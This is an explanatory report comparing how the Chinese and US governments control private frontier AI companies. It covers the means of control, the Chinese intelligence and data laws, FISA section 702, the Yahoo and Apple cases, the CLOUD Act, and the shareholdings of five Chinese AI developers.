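# Government control of private frontier AI companies in China and the United States

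## What it means for a government to control a company

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Private shareholders own most of these companies, but both governments regard the models as a matter of national security, and each has at times wanted something that a company did not want to give. Observers disagree about what such episodes reveal, and about whether the companies are private only in name. Public debate often frames the matter as one of "nationalization", a term that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A government can decide what a company sells, and to whom, without owning any of it.

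Control is a government's ability to stop a company from doing what it otherwise would, or to make it do what it would otherwise refuse. A government might stop a sale, a stock market listing or an export, or it might direct a company to merge with a rival or hand over a model. Stopping a company is usually easier than directing it. An official can stop a listing by withholding one required approval, but directing a research company depends on months of work by people who know more about the technology than any official does, and who can resign. A government might therefore be able to block the export of a company's model but unable to make its engineers train a better one.

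In *Beyond Ownership*, a law review article on Chinese companies, Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) acknowledge that regulation dilutes owners' rights in every economy. They think this intrusion becomes acute when officials fail to follow clear rules or to enforce them neutrally.

### Six means of control

Governments have six main means of getting their way, and a serious dispute usually involves several of them.

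- Shares and votes. Whoever holds most of the votes can choose the board and, through it, the managers. A golden share, a small state holding with special rights such as a board seat or a veto, gives some of the same influence cheaply. DeepSeek took its first outside investment from the Chinese government, according to Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.
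- Legal orders. A regulator or court issues an instruction or a penalty. China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8 billion ($1.2 billion) after Didi chose on its own to list in New York in 2021, as Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, recount.
- Licences and market access. A company needs permission to sell, export or operate. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went through a registration process in order to release models openly and license them overseas, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported.
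- Government purchasing. A large buyer can set terms or take its business away. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes.
- Pressure on individuals. Officials act on a founder or an engineer instead of the company. The spouses and children of some Chinese AI executives now need government approval for even a short trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report that 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays.
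- Informal requests. An official asks, and the company complies without an order. In 2010 China's economic planning agency called in the main cooking-oil producers for "interviews" and told them to freeze prices for four months, which they did, although cooking oil was not among the goods whose prices the agency could legally set. The case comes from Milhaupt and Zheng.

Licences mostly let a government stop a company from doing something, while votes and contracts can also let it direct what the company does. Government purchasing can also affect a company's dealings with other businesses. Hegseth also appeared to threaten to bar the Pentagon's suppliers from "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, which, as Chatham House points out, relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. Informal requests have little force of their own, and an executive who agrees to one is usually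 thinking about the other five means of control.

### Ownership as a guide

Shares are the easiest of these to count, and American rules often rely on them. Guidance on battery tax credits from December 2023, for instance, sets the threshold for control by certain foreign governments at 25 percent, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*. Milhaupt and Zheng argue that in China, the state's shareholdings overstate its control over the companies it owns and understate its control over private ones.

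Their best evidence that state ownership does not guarantee control is a failed order. In March 2010, the agency that holds the central government's shares told 78 state-owned groups whose main business was not property to leave the real estate market. By December 2012, fewer than a quarter had complied, and many had expanded their property business. When officials got two state-owned liquor makers to drop their minimum resale prices, they used a warning from the price regulator, as they might have done with a private company, rather than the state's votes as a shareholder.

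A government can have strong power to direct a company it does not own. The cooking-oil freeze is one example, and the takeover of Rizhao Steel, a private producer, is a harsher one. In 2009 a state-owned steel group took 67 percent of Rizhao under a restructuring plan that the provincial government had drawn up. The owner, Du Shuanghua, had objected repeatedly and had moved 30 percent of the company's assets into a Hong Kong listing to resist the deal.

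Milhaupt and Zheng explain both halves by what they call capture. Because officials hand out credit, subsidies and permits, and property rights are insecure, large companies of every kind prosper by supporting the political leadership's goals in return for protection. Of the 100 largest private companies, 95 had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a body of the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government together), such as a people's congress. The arrangement also gives companies influence over officials, which is one reason the state-owned groups could avoid complying with the real estate order.

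The two scholars say their evidence is circumstantial, and it is older than the present AI companies. They also do not call ownership irrelevant, and later data support their caution. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?* (Kennedy and Mazzocco, 2023) summarises a study by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Milhaupt of 3,446 listed Chinese companies. A 2015 policy required state-owned companies to write a role for the Communist Party into their charters. By the end of 2018, roughly nine in ten had done so, compared with about 6 percent of private companies. The gap is wide, but it combines the effect of ownership with the effect of the policy, which addressed only state-owned companies.

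The US government has also influenced a company before taking ownership of it. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold bailout money. The government acquired its 60 percent stake that June.

### Where a government can reach a company

All six means depend on jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over a company, its people, its property or its business. Jurisdiction can be based on where the company is registered, where it operates, or where its staff, servers, chips or customers are, and these are often in different countries. In many Chinese technology companies, the business that does the work in China sits under an offshore holding company, a parent registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands. Registration there determines little beyond which courts rule on a disputed share transfer.

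Small differences in how a company operates can change which law applies. China's proposed export controls on AI would cover a model that a company places on foreign servers, but not the same model when foreigners use it through a website or an app. Chinese exit rules in force since 15 September 2026 let officials ban a citizen from leaving the country for breaking export-control rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. American export rules apply to certain advanced chips even after they have left the United States.

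Osier is a hypothetical company whose parent company is in the Cayman Islands. Its founder, a Chinese citizen, built its first model in Hangzhou and then moved to Singapore, where the staff now work. The founder's spouse and parents stayed in China. Osier rents servers in Singapore that run on American-designed chips, and most of its customers are businesses in the United States.

| Part of Osier | Government with the most direct reach | What that government can do |
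|---|---|---|
| Parent company and share register | Cayman Islands | Have its courts freeze or undo a transfer of shares |
| Founder's family, and the founder on any visit home | China | Refuse permission to travel, question, detain |
| Technology first developed in Hangzhou | China | Demand an export licence, and penalise a transfer without one |
| Staff, office and servers | Singapore | Enforce local law, withdraw work passes, search premises |
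| Supply of further chips | United States | Refuse an export licence |
| Customers and their payments | United States | Forbid the purchases |

Suppose an American company offers to buy Osier, the founder wants to sell, and Beijing objects. Chinese officials have no authority over the Cayman register or the Singapore office, but they can threaten to stop the founder's family from travelling. Whether this stops the sale depends on the founder's votes. A founder with 80 percent of the votes can call off the sale, but if the founder has only 5 percent, the other shareholders may go ahead anyway. Pressure on a person gives a government only as much control over a company as that person has, so ownership still matters when a government works through individuals. DeepSeek is an extreme case. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) puts its founder's stake in its Chinese operating company at 81.6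 percent.

Washington could punish disobedience by depriving Osier of most of its revenue and its next generation of chips, but Osier could still disobey and carry on as a smaller company. Singapore has police powers over nearly everything Osier uses, though it may have no interest in the quarrel. A real dispute of this kind arose over Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

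### Testing for control

A list of a government's powers shows what it could do to a company. To learn what it can do in practice, one has to find a case in which the two wanted different things, then ask who prevailed, by what means, what the winner gave up, and who could review the outcome. What the winner gave up matters because a government that loses a lot in winning once may not try again. Review matters because a company that can challenge an order before an independent judge may lose at first but win later.

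The cancelled listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, shows how the test works. In late 2020 Ant was about to raise $37 billion on the stock market. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing cancelled the listing after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in public. It later fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion ($2.7 billion). The state prevailed by stopping something the company wanted to do. The companies suffered the immediate harm. The state may have suffered some later, since by 2025 Xi Jinping was hosting technology executives at a symposium and the government had passed a law to promote the private economy, which many observers read as a retreat. Milhaupt and Zheng had already described a system in which the Communist Party holds the real lawmaking power and procedural checks are weak, so Ant had little prospect of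 an independent hearing.

A serious weakness of the test is that it cannot distinguish a company that obeys in advance from one that officials leave alone, because neither has a visible conflict with the state. Nye and Sun argue that Chinese companies now normally adjust their plans to the state's priorities before anyone tells them to, partly because the state controls access to computing power. They call this "proactive alignment." One of their examples is Zhipu, which moved its training to processors from the Chinese company Huawei before any explicit directive required it. But the United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so Zhipu might have turned to Huawei without any political motive, because American chips had become hard to get.

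The charter study is better evidence, because some private companies added a role for the Party to their charters even though Lin and Milhaupt could find no document that required it. But most of these amendments were symbolic and didn't affect decisions or staffing, and about 94 percent of private companies made none. Researchers can also measure what companies want before any dispute begins. In a 2019 experiment described by CSIS, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu surveyed Chinese firms looking for investors and found that, on average, they disliked investors with government ties, especially ties to the central government. The lack of open conflict therefore probably hides some disagreement. Nobody has measured how much it hides among AI companies, and a lack of conflict is poor evidence for either side.

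Informal requests are also hard to prove because they leave little on paper. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C exporters for fixing prices, the exporters replied that their government had compelled them, and China's commerce ministry supported them in court. In 2011 a federal judge in New York found that none of the laws and regulations they cited required them to fix prices, though an appeals court threw the case out a decade later. Milhaupt and Zheng object that the judge looked only at the formal texts. Their objection is fair, but a company sued for price-fixing has a strong incentive to say it had no choice.

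### Four views

Writers on the subject hold four main views, two about each country.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state and say the companies' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, see China's private AI companies as autonomous within limits: the state typically holds a minority stake and influences strategy, while private managers, often the founders, run the business.

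*Soft Nationalization* partly supports the view that American companies are private and that the courts protect them. It calls a government consolidation of frontier AI development "legally, politically, and practically unlikely" but expects officials to gain influence through many smaller steps.

In *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack*, Lincicome (2026) argues that the United States is moving toward state control, which the paper calls "state corporatism". In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts 40 companies in which the federal government now owns shares and calls the stakes "bids for control".

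## Laws that make companies hand over data or help intelligence services

China and the United States both have laws that require private companies, whoever owns them, to give the government data or help its intelligence services. American officials often cite the Chinese laws as a reason not to trust Chinese companies with foreigners' data, and some European officials now have a similar worry about American companies. The written laws let both governments demand many of the same things. The two countries differ more in what a company can do in response.

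### The Chinese laws, article by article

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 was China's first public law on its intelligence agencies. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 14 lets an agency seek "necessary" help from a particular organisation or citizen. The translation in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses "request" for this power, while China Justice Observer (2020) uses the stronger "require". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

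Article 16 of the law lets intelligence officials enter restricted premises, question people and collect files, and article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. A company can report abuses to the authorities, but the law gives judges no role in approving demands.

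A May 2017 draft of the law listed enterprises, political parties and social organisations among those with a duty to help intelligence services. The final text uses only the word "organisations". Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, interprets this as a deliberate choice to leave no kind of organisation out. In her reading, the duty covers foreign companies' branches in China but not their parent companies abroad, and it can cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The duty also applies to Chinese citizens overseas. The founder of Osier, the hypothetical company in Singapore, would owe it as a Chinese citizen, even though Osier's parent company is in the Cayman Islands.

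Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security organs need their data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", but the approval comes from inside the government. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include a model's parameters and its users' conversations. Article 48 sets a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $7,400 to $74,000) for a company that refuses, with smaller fines for the managers responsible. Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval.

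Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law (article 28 before the amendments of October 2025) also obliges network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. This wording comes from CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The article sets no limit on how much work the assistance may involve. The original version of the law imposed the same range of fines for refusal as the Data Security Law does. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 is more specific and requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption in terrorism cases. Regulators also get more routine access to AI companies through separate rules on content and registration.

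### Whether article 7 creates an enforceable duty

Article 7 is the most quoted of these provisions, and scholars disagree about how much it requires. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, thinks foreign commentary exaggerates it. Several features of the text support his view. Article 7 is one of the law's general principles, and the help it calls for must be lawful. Article 11 directs the agencies' work at foreign organisations and individuals who harm China's security or interests, and at those acting with them. The law penalises obstructing intelligence work or leaking its secrets, but it sets no specific penalty for declining to help.

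Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, also defended the law in the Financial Times in 2019, calling article 7 "often misunderstood". A reply in The Diplomat, *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), objected that the law asks ordinary citizens to defend national security against threats it does not specify.

Murray Scot Tanner's closer reading of the law in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, first published by Lawfare in July 2017, counts against Daum's position. Tanner notes that the law lets officials detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but does not define the word or distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help. A refusal under article 7 could therefore become an offence if officials chose to call it obstruction. Tanner also finds little limit on the law's subject matter, since article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi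 Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which includes economic and technological matters. Tanner has the stronger argument on obstruction, because the officials who make the demand would also be the first to interpret the word.

In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a declaration in which two Chinese lawyers said that no Chinese law could make the company plant spying devices or backdoors in its telecommunications equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the limits of these laws matter little if no court will stop officials who exceed them.

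Daum doubts the alarming reading of the law, but he doesn't conclude that Chinese companies are free to refuse. His 2024 essay is titled *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. Carlsson likewise attributes the difficulty of refusing to power relations and custom rather than to any statute. If they are right, repealing article 7 would change little. The dispute matters even less where the state wants data, because the Data Security Law explicitly requires companies to cooperate and sets a fine for refusing. A $74,000 fine would hardly trouble a large AI company, but the detention of a manager or the loss of a licence would.

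In a bulletin for American businesses, the U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the Chinese laws widen Beijing's legal grounds for "accessing and controlling data held by U.S. firms in China". It added that China might compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist its intelligence services.

### Section 702 and the Yahoo case

The nearest American counterpart is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American providers. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will store and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government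 then sends directives to providers without seeking the court's approval for each target. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but providers must still obey existing directives until those directives expire, according to *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The court reportedly approved a new certification in March, which allows collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senior members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications, which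 would not protect foreigners. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally have to get a separate court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

In 2024 Congress also extended the law's duty to help from telephone, email and cloud companies to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The law probably covered AI companies that store their users' conversations even before this change, although no published ruling appears to address this.

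A provider can challenge a directive before the surveillance court. Yahoo did so in 2007, after the government sent it directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that searching its customers' accounts without individual warrants violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day if Yahoo continued to refuse, and the company began handing over data in May while it appealed.

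Yahoo lost the appeal in August 2008. The review court accepted that a provider may assert its customers' constitutional rights, but held that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind needs no warrant. The court published a redacted ruling in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, and Yahoo could not officially identify itself as the company in the case until 2013. In this conflict between state and company, the government prevailed and gave up little. Yahoo got a hearing before independent judges, but its customers knew nothing about it.

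The case also bears on the present lapse, because the Protect America Act had expired in February 2008, before the lower court ruled, and the judge held that directives issued under it were still binding. The Congressional Research Service cites this decision in its analysis of section 702. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating in June 2026 and go to court, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides of the debate expect such challenges to fail. A provider that defies the court also risks being held in contempt.

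Directives can require more than copies of stored messages, because the law obliges a provider to supply any "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had written software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming mail for particular characters, in response to a classified demand. Yahoo called the report misleading but did not release the demand. If Reuters was right, an American company has built a new surveillance tool under a secret order, and Yahoo appears not to have challenged the order in court this time.

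### National security letters

The FBI can demand some customer records from a communications provider without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. The letter can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. A senior official only has to certify that the records are relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The letter usually comes with an order that bars the provider from revealing it.

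A national security letter with a secrecy order is closer to the Chinese model than most American procedures are, but the recipient can ask a federal court to set the letter aside and can require the government to justify the secrecy order before a judge. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, sued over a letter he received in 2004. The FBI eventually dropped its demand for the records, but Merrill could not identify himself publicly until 2010, and a judge lifted the last restrictions only in 2015.

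### Apple's refusal to write software

The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a judge could use it to make a telephone company help the FBI install devices that recorded the numbers people dialled. Prosecutors later used it to get help with locked phones.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without that protection. Apple refused, arguing that the All Writs Act did not authorise such an order and that code is a form of speech, which the government may not compel. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. The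 FBI replied that the order concerned a single phone and that only Apple could do the work.

The day before the hearing, the FBI told the court that an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. A week later, the FBI had the phone's data and withdrew its request. Apple therefore did not have to write the software and faced no penalty, and the FBI avoided a ruling it might have lost. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had already ruled that the All Writs Act did not let him order Apple to unlock a phone. Neither magistrate judge's decision binds other courts, so it remains unsettled whether a judge can make a company write new software.

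Retraining an AI model or removing its safeguards could take far more work than writing the software demanded of Apple, so a company would have a stronger argument that the burden was unreasonable. The All Writs Act also applies only in support of an existing case, so officials could not use it as a general power over research. They would be more likely to try the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to give priority to national defense orders.

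### Data stored in another country

American authorities can obtain data that a provider stores abroad. In 2013 a judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, some of which were in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft objected that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is. Prosecutors still need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of messages. The act lets a provider object that disclosure would break foreign law, but only the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. For other countries, a provider has to rely on a court's general willingness to consider foreign law.

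American courts don't always excuse companies that say foreign law forbids them to hand over data. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's finances. The banks had said Chinese law forbade them to comply. Article 36 of China's later Data Security Law could put a Chinese AI company with American business in the same position.

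On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into government purchasing examined what the CLOUD Act means for France's public data. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath. Senator Dany Wattebled asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests unfounded requests and tries to redirect them to the customer. His answer about the law is sound, because a French subsidiary cannot take data out of its American parent's legal control. His assurance that it had never happened is weaker evidence, because secrecy orders might keep a French executive from knowing about a demand.

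Foreign regulators have raised a similar concern about DeepSeek, which stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

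South Korea's regulator got further, finding in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting consent or disclosing the transfers. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve security and had stopped on 10 April. The regulator told it to delete the prompts already transferred.

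In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful content. European law allows companies to transfer personal data to China only if it gets protection equivalent to Europe's. DeepSeek had not convinced the commissioner that its users' data would be protected to that standard, given Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access. None of the three regulators announced evidence that Chinese intelligence agencies had received anyone's data from DeepSeek.

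### Public evidence about AI companies

In June 2025, a senior US State Department official made the most direct public allegation against a Chinese AI company, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network and had willingly helped China's military and intelligence operations. The official gave no public proof. Even if the claim is correct, willing help would not show that the state had used its power to compel the company.

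The little evidence from other Chinese technology companies is hard to interpret. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over transfers of European data to China, TikTok said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for that data. But a company that had received a secret request might have to deny it.

At least one US demand for user data from an AI company is public. In October 2025, Forbes reported on an ordinary criminal warrant, signed by a judge, that ordered OpenAI to identify one ChatGPT user, whom investigators suspected of running child abuse websites. OpenAI supplied data. The company also publishes counts of the government requests it receives. Less is known publicly about the use of Section 702, because the government publishes the number of targets but not which companies supplied their messages. There appears to be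 no public record of either government using any of these laws to obtain a model's parameters or to make a company alter a model.

Because of secrecy, this is weak evidence that no such order exists, especially in China, which publishes no comparable statistics and has no known equivalent of the Yahoo case. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts don't accept suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, or over steps that police and state security organs take under the criminal procedure law.

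| Power | Who issues the order | Is a judge involved? | Can the company contest it? | Can the company disclose it? | Can the company be made to build something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law, articles 7 and 14 | Intelligence agencies | No | It can report abuses; no clear route to court | No, if it would reveal intelligence secrets | Unclear; the text sets no limit beyond "necessary" help |
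| China: Data Security Law, article 35 | Police or state security organs | No; approval is internal | Little prospect in court | Secrecy laws may forbid it | Probably not; the article concerns data collection |
| China: Cybersecurity Law, article 30 | Police or national security agencies | The article requires none | Little prospect in court | Secrecy laws may forbid it | Possibly; "technical support" has no stated limit |
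| US: section 702 directive (law expired; existing directives still bind) | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Yes, for the yearly certification but not for each target | Yes, in the surveillance court, with appeals | Only as part of a broad numerical range | Possibly; Reuters' account of Yahoo suggests so |
| US: national security letter | FBI and some other agencies | Only if someone goes to court | Yes, in federal court | Usually not, but it can challenge the secrecy order | No |
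| US: warrant for stored data, including data abroad under the CLOUD Act | A judge, at the government's request | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless a court orders secrecy | No; it covers data the company already controls |
| US: All Writs Act order | A judge, usually at the government's request | Yes | Yes, as Apple did | Usually, unless a court seals the case | Unsettled |

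## Who owns and votes in five Chinese AI companies

China's intelligence and data laws apply to a company regardless of who owns it, but the state's influence as a shareholder depends on which shares it holds. In August 2026 WireScreen, a corporate ownership data company, traced the shareholders of five independent Chinese developers of frontier models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. None began as a state-owned company, and at least three still have their founder in control. The state invested later, mostly through investment funds, so its involvement is easy to miss and its significance is hard to judge.

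### The offshore parent and the Chinese operating company

Most of the five companies started out with two corporate layers. The upper layer is an offshore holding company, usually with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Venture capital firms and founders hold shares in the holding company, which is normally the one that sells shares to the public. The lower layer is the Chinese operating company, which has the licences, employees and revenue. Chinese government bodies generally hold their shares in the operating company.

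The operating company and its offshore parent have separate share registers. The operating company files its register in China, where anyone can consult it. The offshore parent files nothing there, and outsiders rarely learn who its shareholders are unless it lists on a stock exchange. Researchers need both registers because the Chinese one omits most foreign investors and the offshore one omits the Chinese state.

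In many Chinese technology groups, the offshore parent owns few or no shares in the operating company. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so the operating company's shareholders sign contracts that pass its profits and their votes to a subsidiary of the parent. A founder listed on the Chinese register as the majority owner may therefore have agreed to vote as the parent directs. Some of the five companies are now simplifying their structures. StepFun dismantled its offshore layer in April 2026, under pressure from regulators.

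### Tracing Moonshot's owners

To calculate look-through ownership, an analyst traces each shareholder back through its owners until reaching a person or a public body. The analyst multiplies the percentages along each chain to get the final owner's share through that chain, then adds the shares if several chains lead to the same owner.

One investment fund, for example, holds 11.8 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, and another holds 4.0 percent. If a city government had supplied a fifth of the first fund's capital and half of the second's, its look-through share would be 2.36 percent through the first fund (0.2 × 11.8) and 2 percent through the second (0.5 × 4.0). The total would be 4.36 percent, although the city's name would not appear on Moonshot's register.

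The actual register has thirteen direct shareholders. The founder, Yang Zhilin, has 51.8 percent, and the others include the two funds, an investment vehicle of the internet company Tencent, and individuals and partnerships. None of the thirteen is a government body, but when WireScreen traced them back to their owners, it found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve, has the largest share, at 7.4 percent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 percent. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's shares in companies, has 1.3 percent, and the city of Yangzhou has 1 percent. Thirteen of the eighteen have 0.6 percent or less each.

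The total depends on what counts as the state. WireScreen leaves out state enterprises (4.5 percent), government-sponsored "guidance funds" (3.6 percent) and state-linked insurers (1.8 percent), and it warns against adding the first two together.

An 18.1 percent interest is large for a company that looks entirely private on its register, but it gives the state less power than a single shareholder with 18.1 percent would have. The eighteen bodies belong to different levels of government, and the largest of them exists to earn returns for pensioners. They also invested through funds, whose managers usually decide how to vote the shares. Even if all eighteen could vote together, they probably could not block a major decision. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for a merger or a change to the charter, so opponents need more than a third of the votes. Yang can pass ordinary resolutions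 alone, unless the charter or a contract provides otherwise.

### Economic interest, votes and control

A look-through percentage measures economic interest, the share of a company's profits or sale price that would eventually reach an owner. Votes can be distributed very differently. Suppose a government owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of a second holding company, which owns 51 percent of an AI developer. The government's look-through share of the developer is only 13.3 percent (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), but it can outvote everyone else at each level and therefore choose the developer's board. It would have far more power over the developer than Moonshot's eighteen government shareholders have over Moonshot, despite having a smaller economic interest.

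DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has an 81.6 percent economic interest in its operating company, counting what he holds through intermediate entities. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other investors joined a funding round in June 2026, reportedly through a partnership that Liang manages. They accepted units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. A national AI fund has only 0.28 percent, but on the reported terms it is the only outside investor with a vote. It cannot outvote Liang. A veto or a board seat would give it much more influence, but WireScreen reports neither.

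MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company with a minority of its shares. His investment vehicles held 22.7 percent after MiniMax sold new shares in July 2026. When the company listed in Hong Kong that January, he had 72.1 percent of the votes, because some shares carry more votes than others. Hong Kong's stock exchange allows up to ten votes a share, but limits every share to one vote on a few matters, such as changing the charter. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent.

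Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Eight of its controlling shareholders, who have agreed to act together, hold a combined 30.2 percent of the company, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. A bloc of that size can often win votes at a listed company whose other shares are widely spread. Government bodies hold 4.9 percent of Zhipu, and Tsinghua, a public university, holds 3.5 percent.

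StepFun is the hardest of the five to assess. WireScreen puts the holding that controls it at 99 percent, but that figure comes from a register filed before StepFun changed its legal form in April 2026. Shanghai state investment vehicles and the state-owned insurer China Life joined a funding round in January 2026, but their percentage stakes were not yet available in August.

| Company | Founder or controlling group | What that figure measures | State holdings found | Status in August 2026 |
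|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | Look-through economic interest in the Chinese company | 0.28%, reportedly with the only outside vote | Private |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | Shares in the Chinese company | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships | Private |
| StepFun | 99% | Shares on an outdated Chinese register | Several state investors, percentages unknown | Private |
| MiniMax | 72.1% | Votes in the listed parent in January 2026 | No figure | Listed in Hong Kong |
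| Zhipu | 30.2% | Shares held by eight allied shareholders | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua | Listed in Hong Kong |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be ranked. WireScreen says its figures are a snapshot from 6 August and, except at MiniMax, cover only the Chinese company. It calculated most of the look-through percentages itself, and the terms of DeepSeek's funding round come from press reports. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed a figure.

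Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both also build their own models. Any influence the state has over Tencent and Alibaba could therefore extend to the start-ups, at least where the two investors' shares carry votes.

### The state as minority investor, regulator and buyer

In their working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, Cheng and Lim studied fifteen companies that China's science ministry had named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The group includes Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business, but none of WireScreen's five. The state owned an average of 6.17 percent of these companies in December 2024. It had no stake in ten of them, and its largest was 41.6 percent, in the surveillance company Hikvision.

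Two examples illustrate their view of the state as an influential minority investor. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of iFlytek, a speech recognition company. It promised not to increase its holding without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. In return, it received a seat on the board and the right to nominate a member of a new strategy committee. A state investment company owns 5.29 percent of the insurer Ping An. The investment company's chairman, who is also its Communist Party secretary, sits on Ping An's board and strategy committee.

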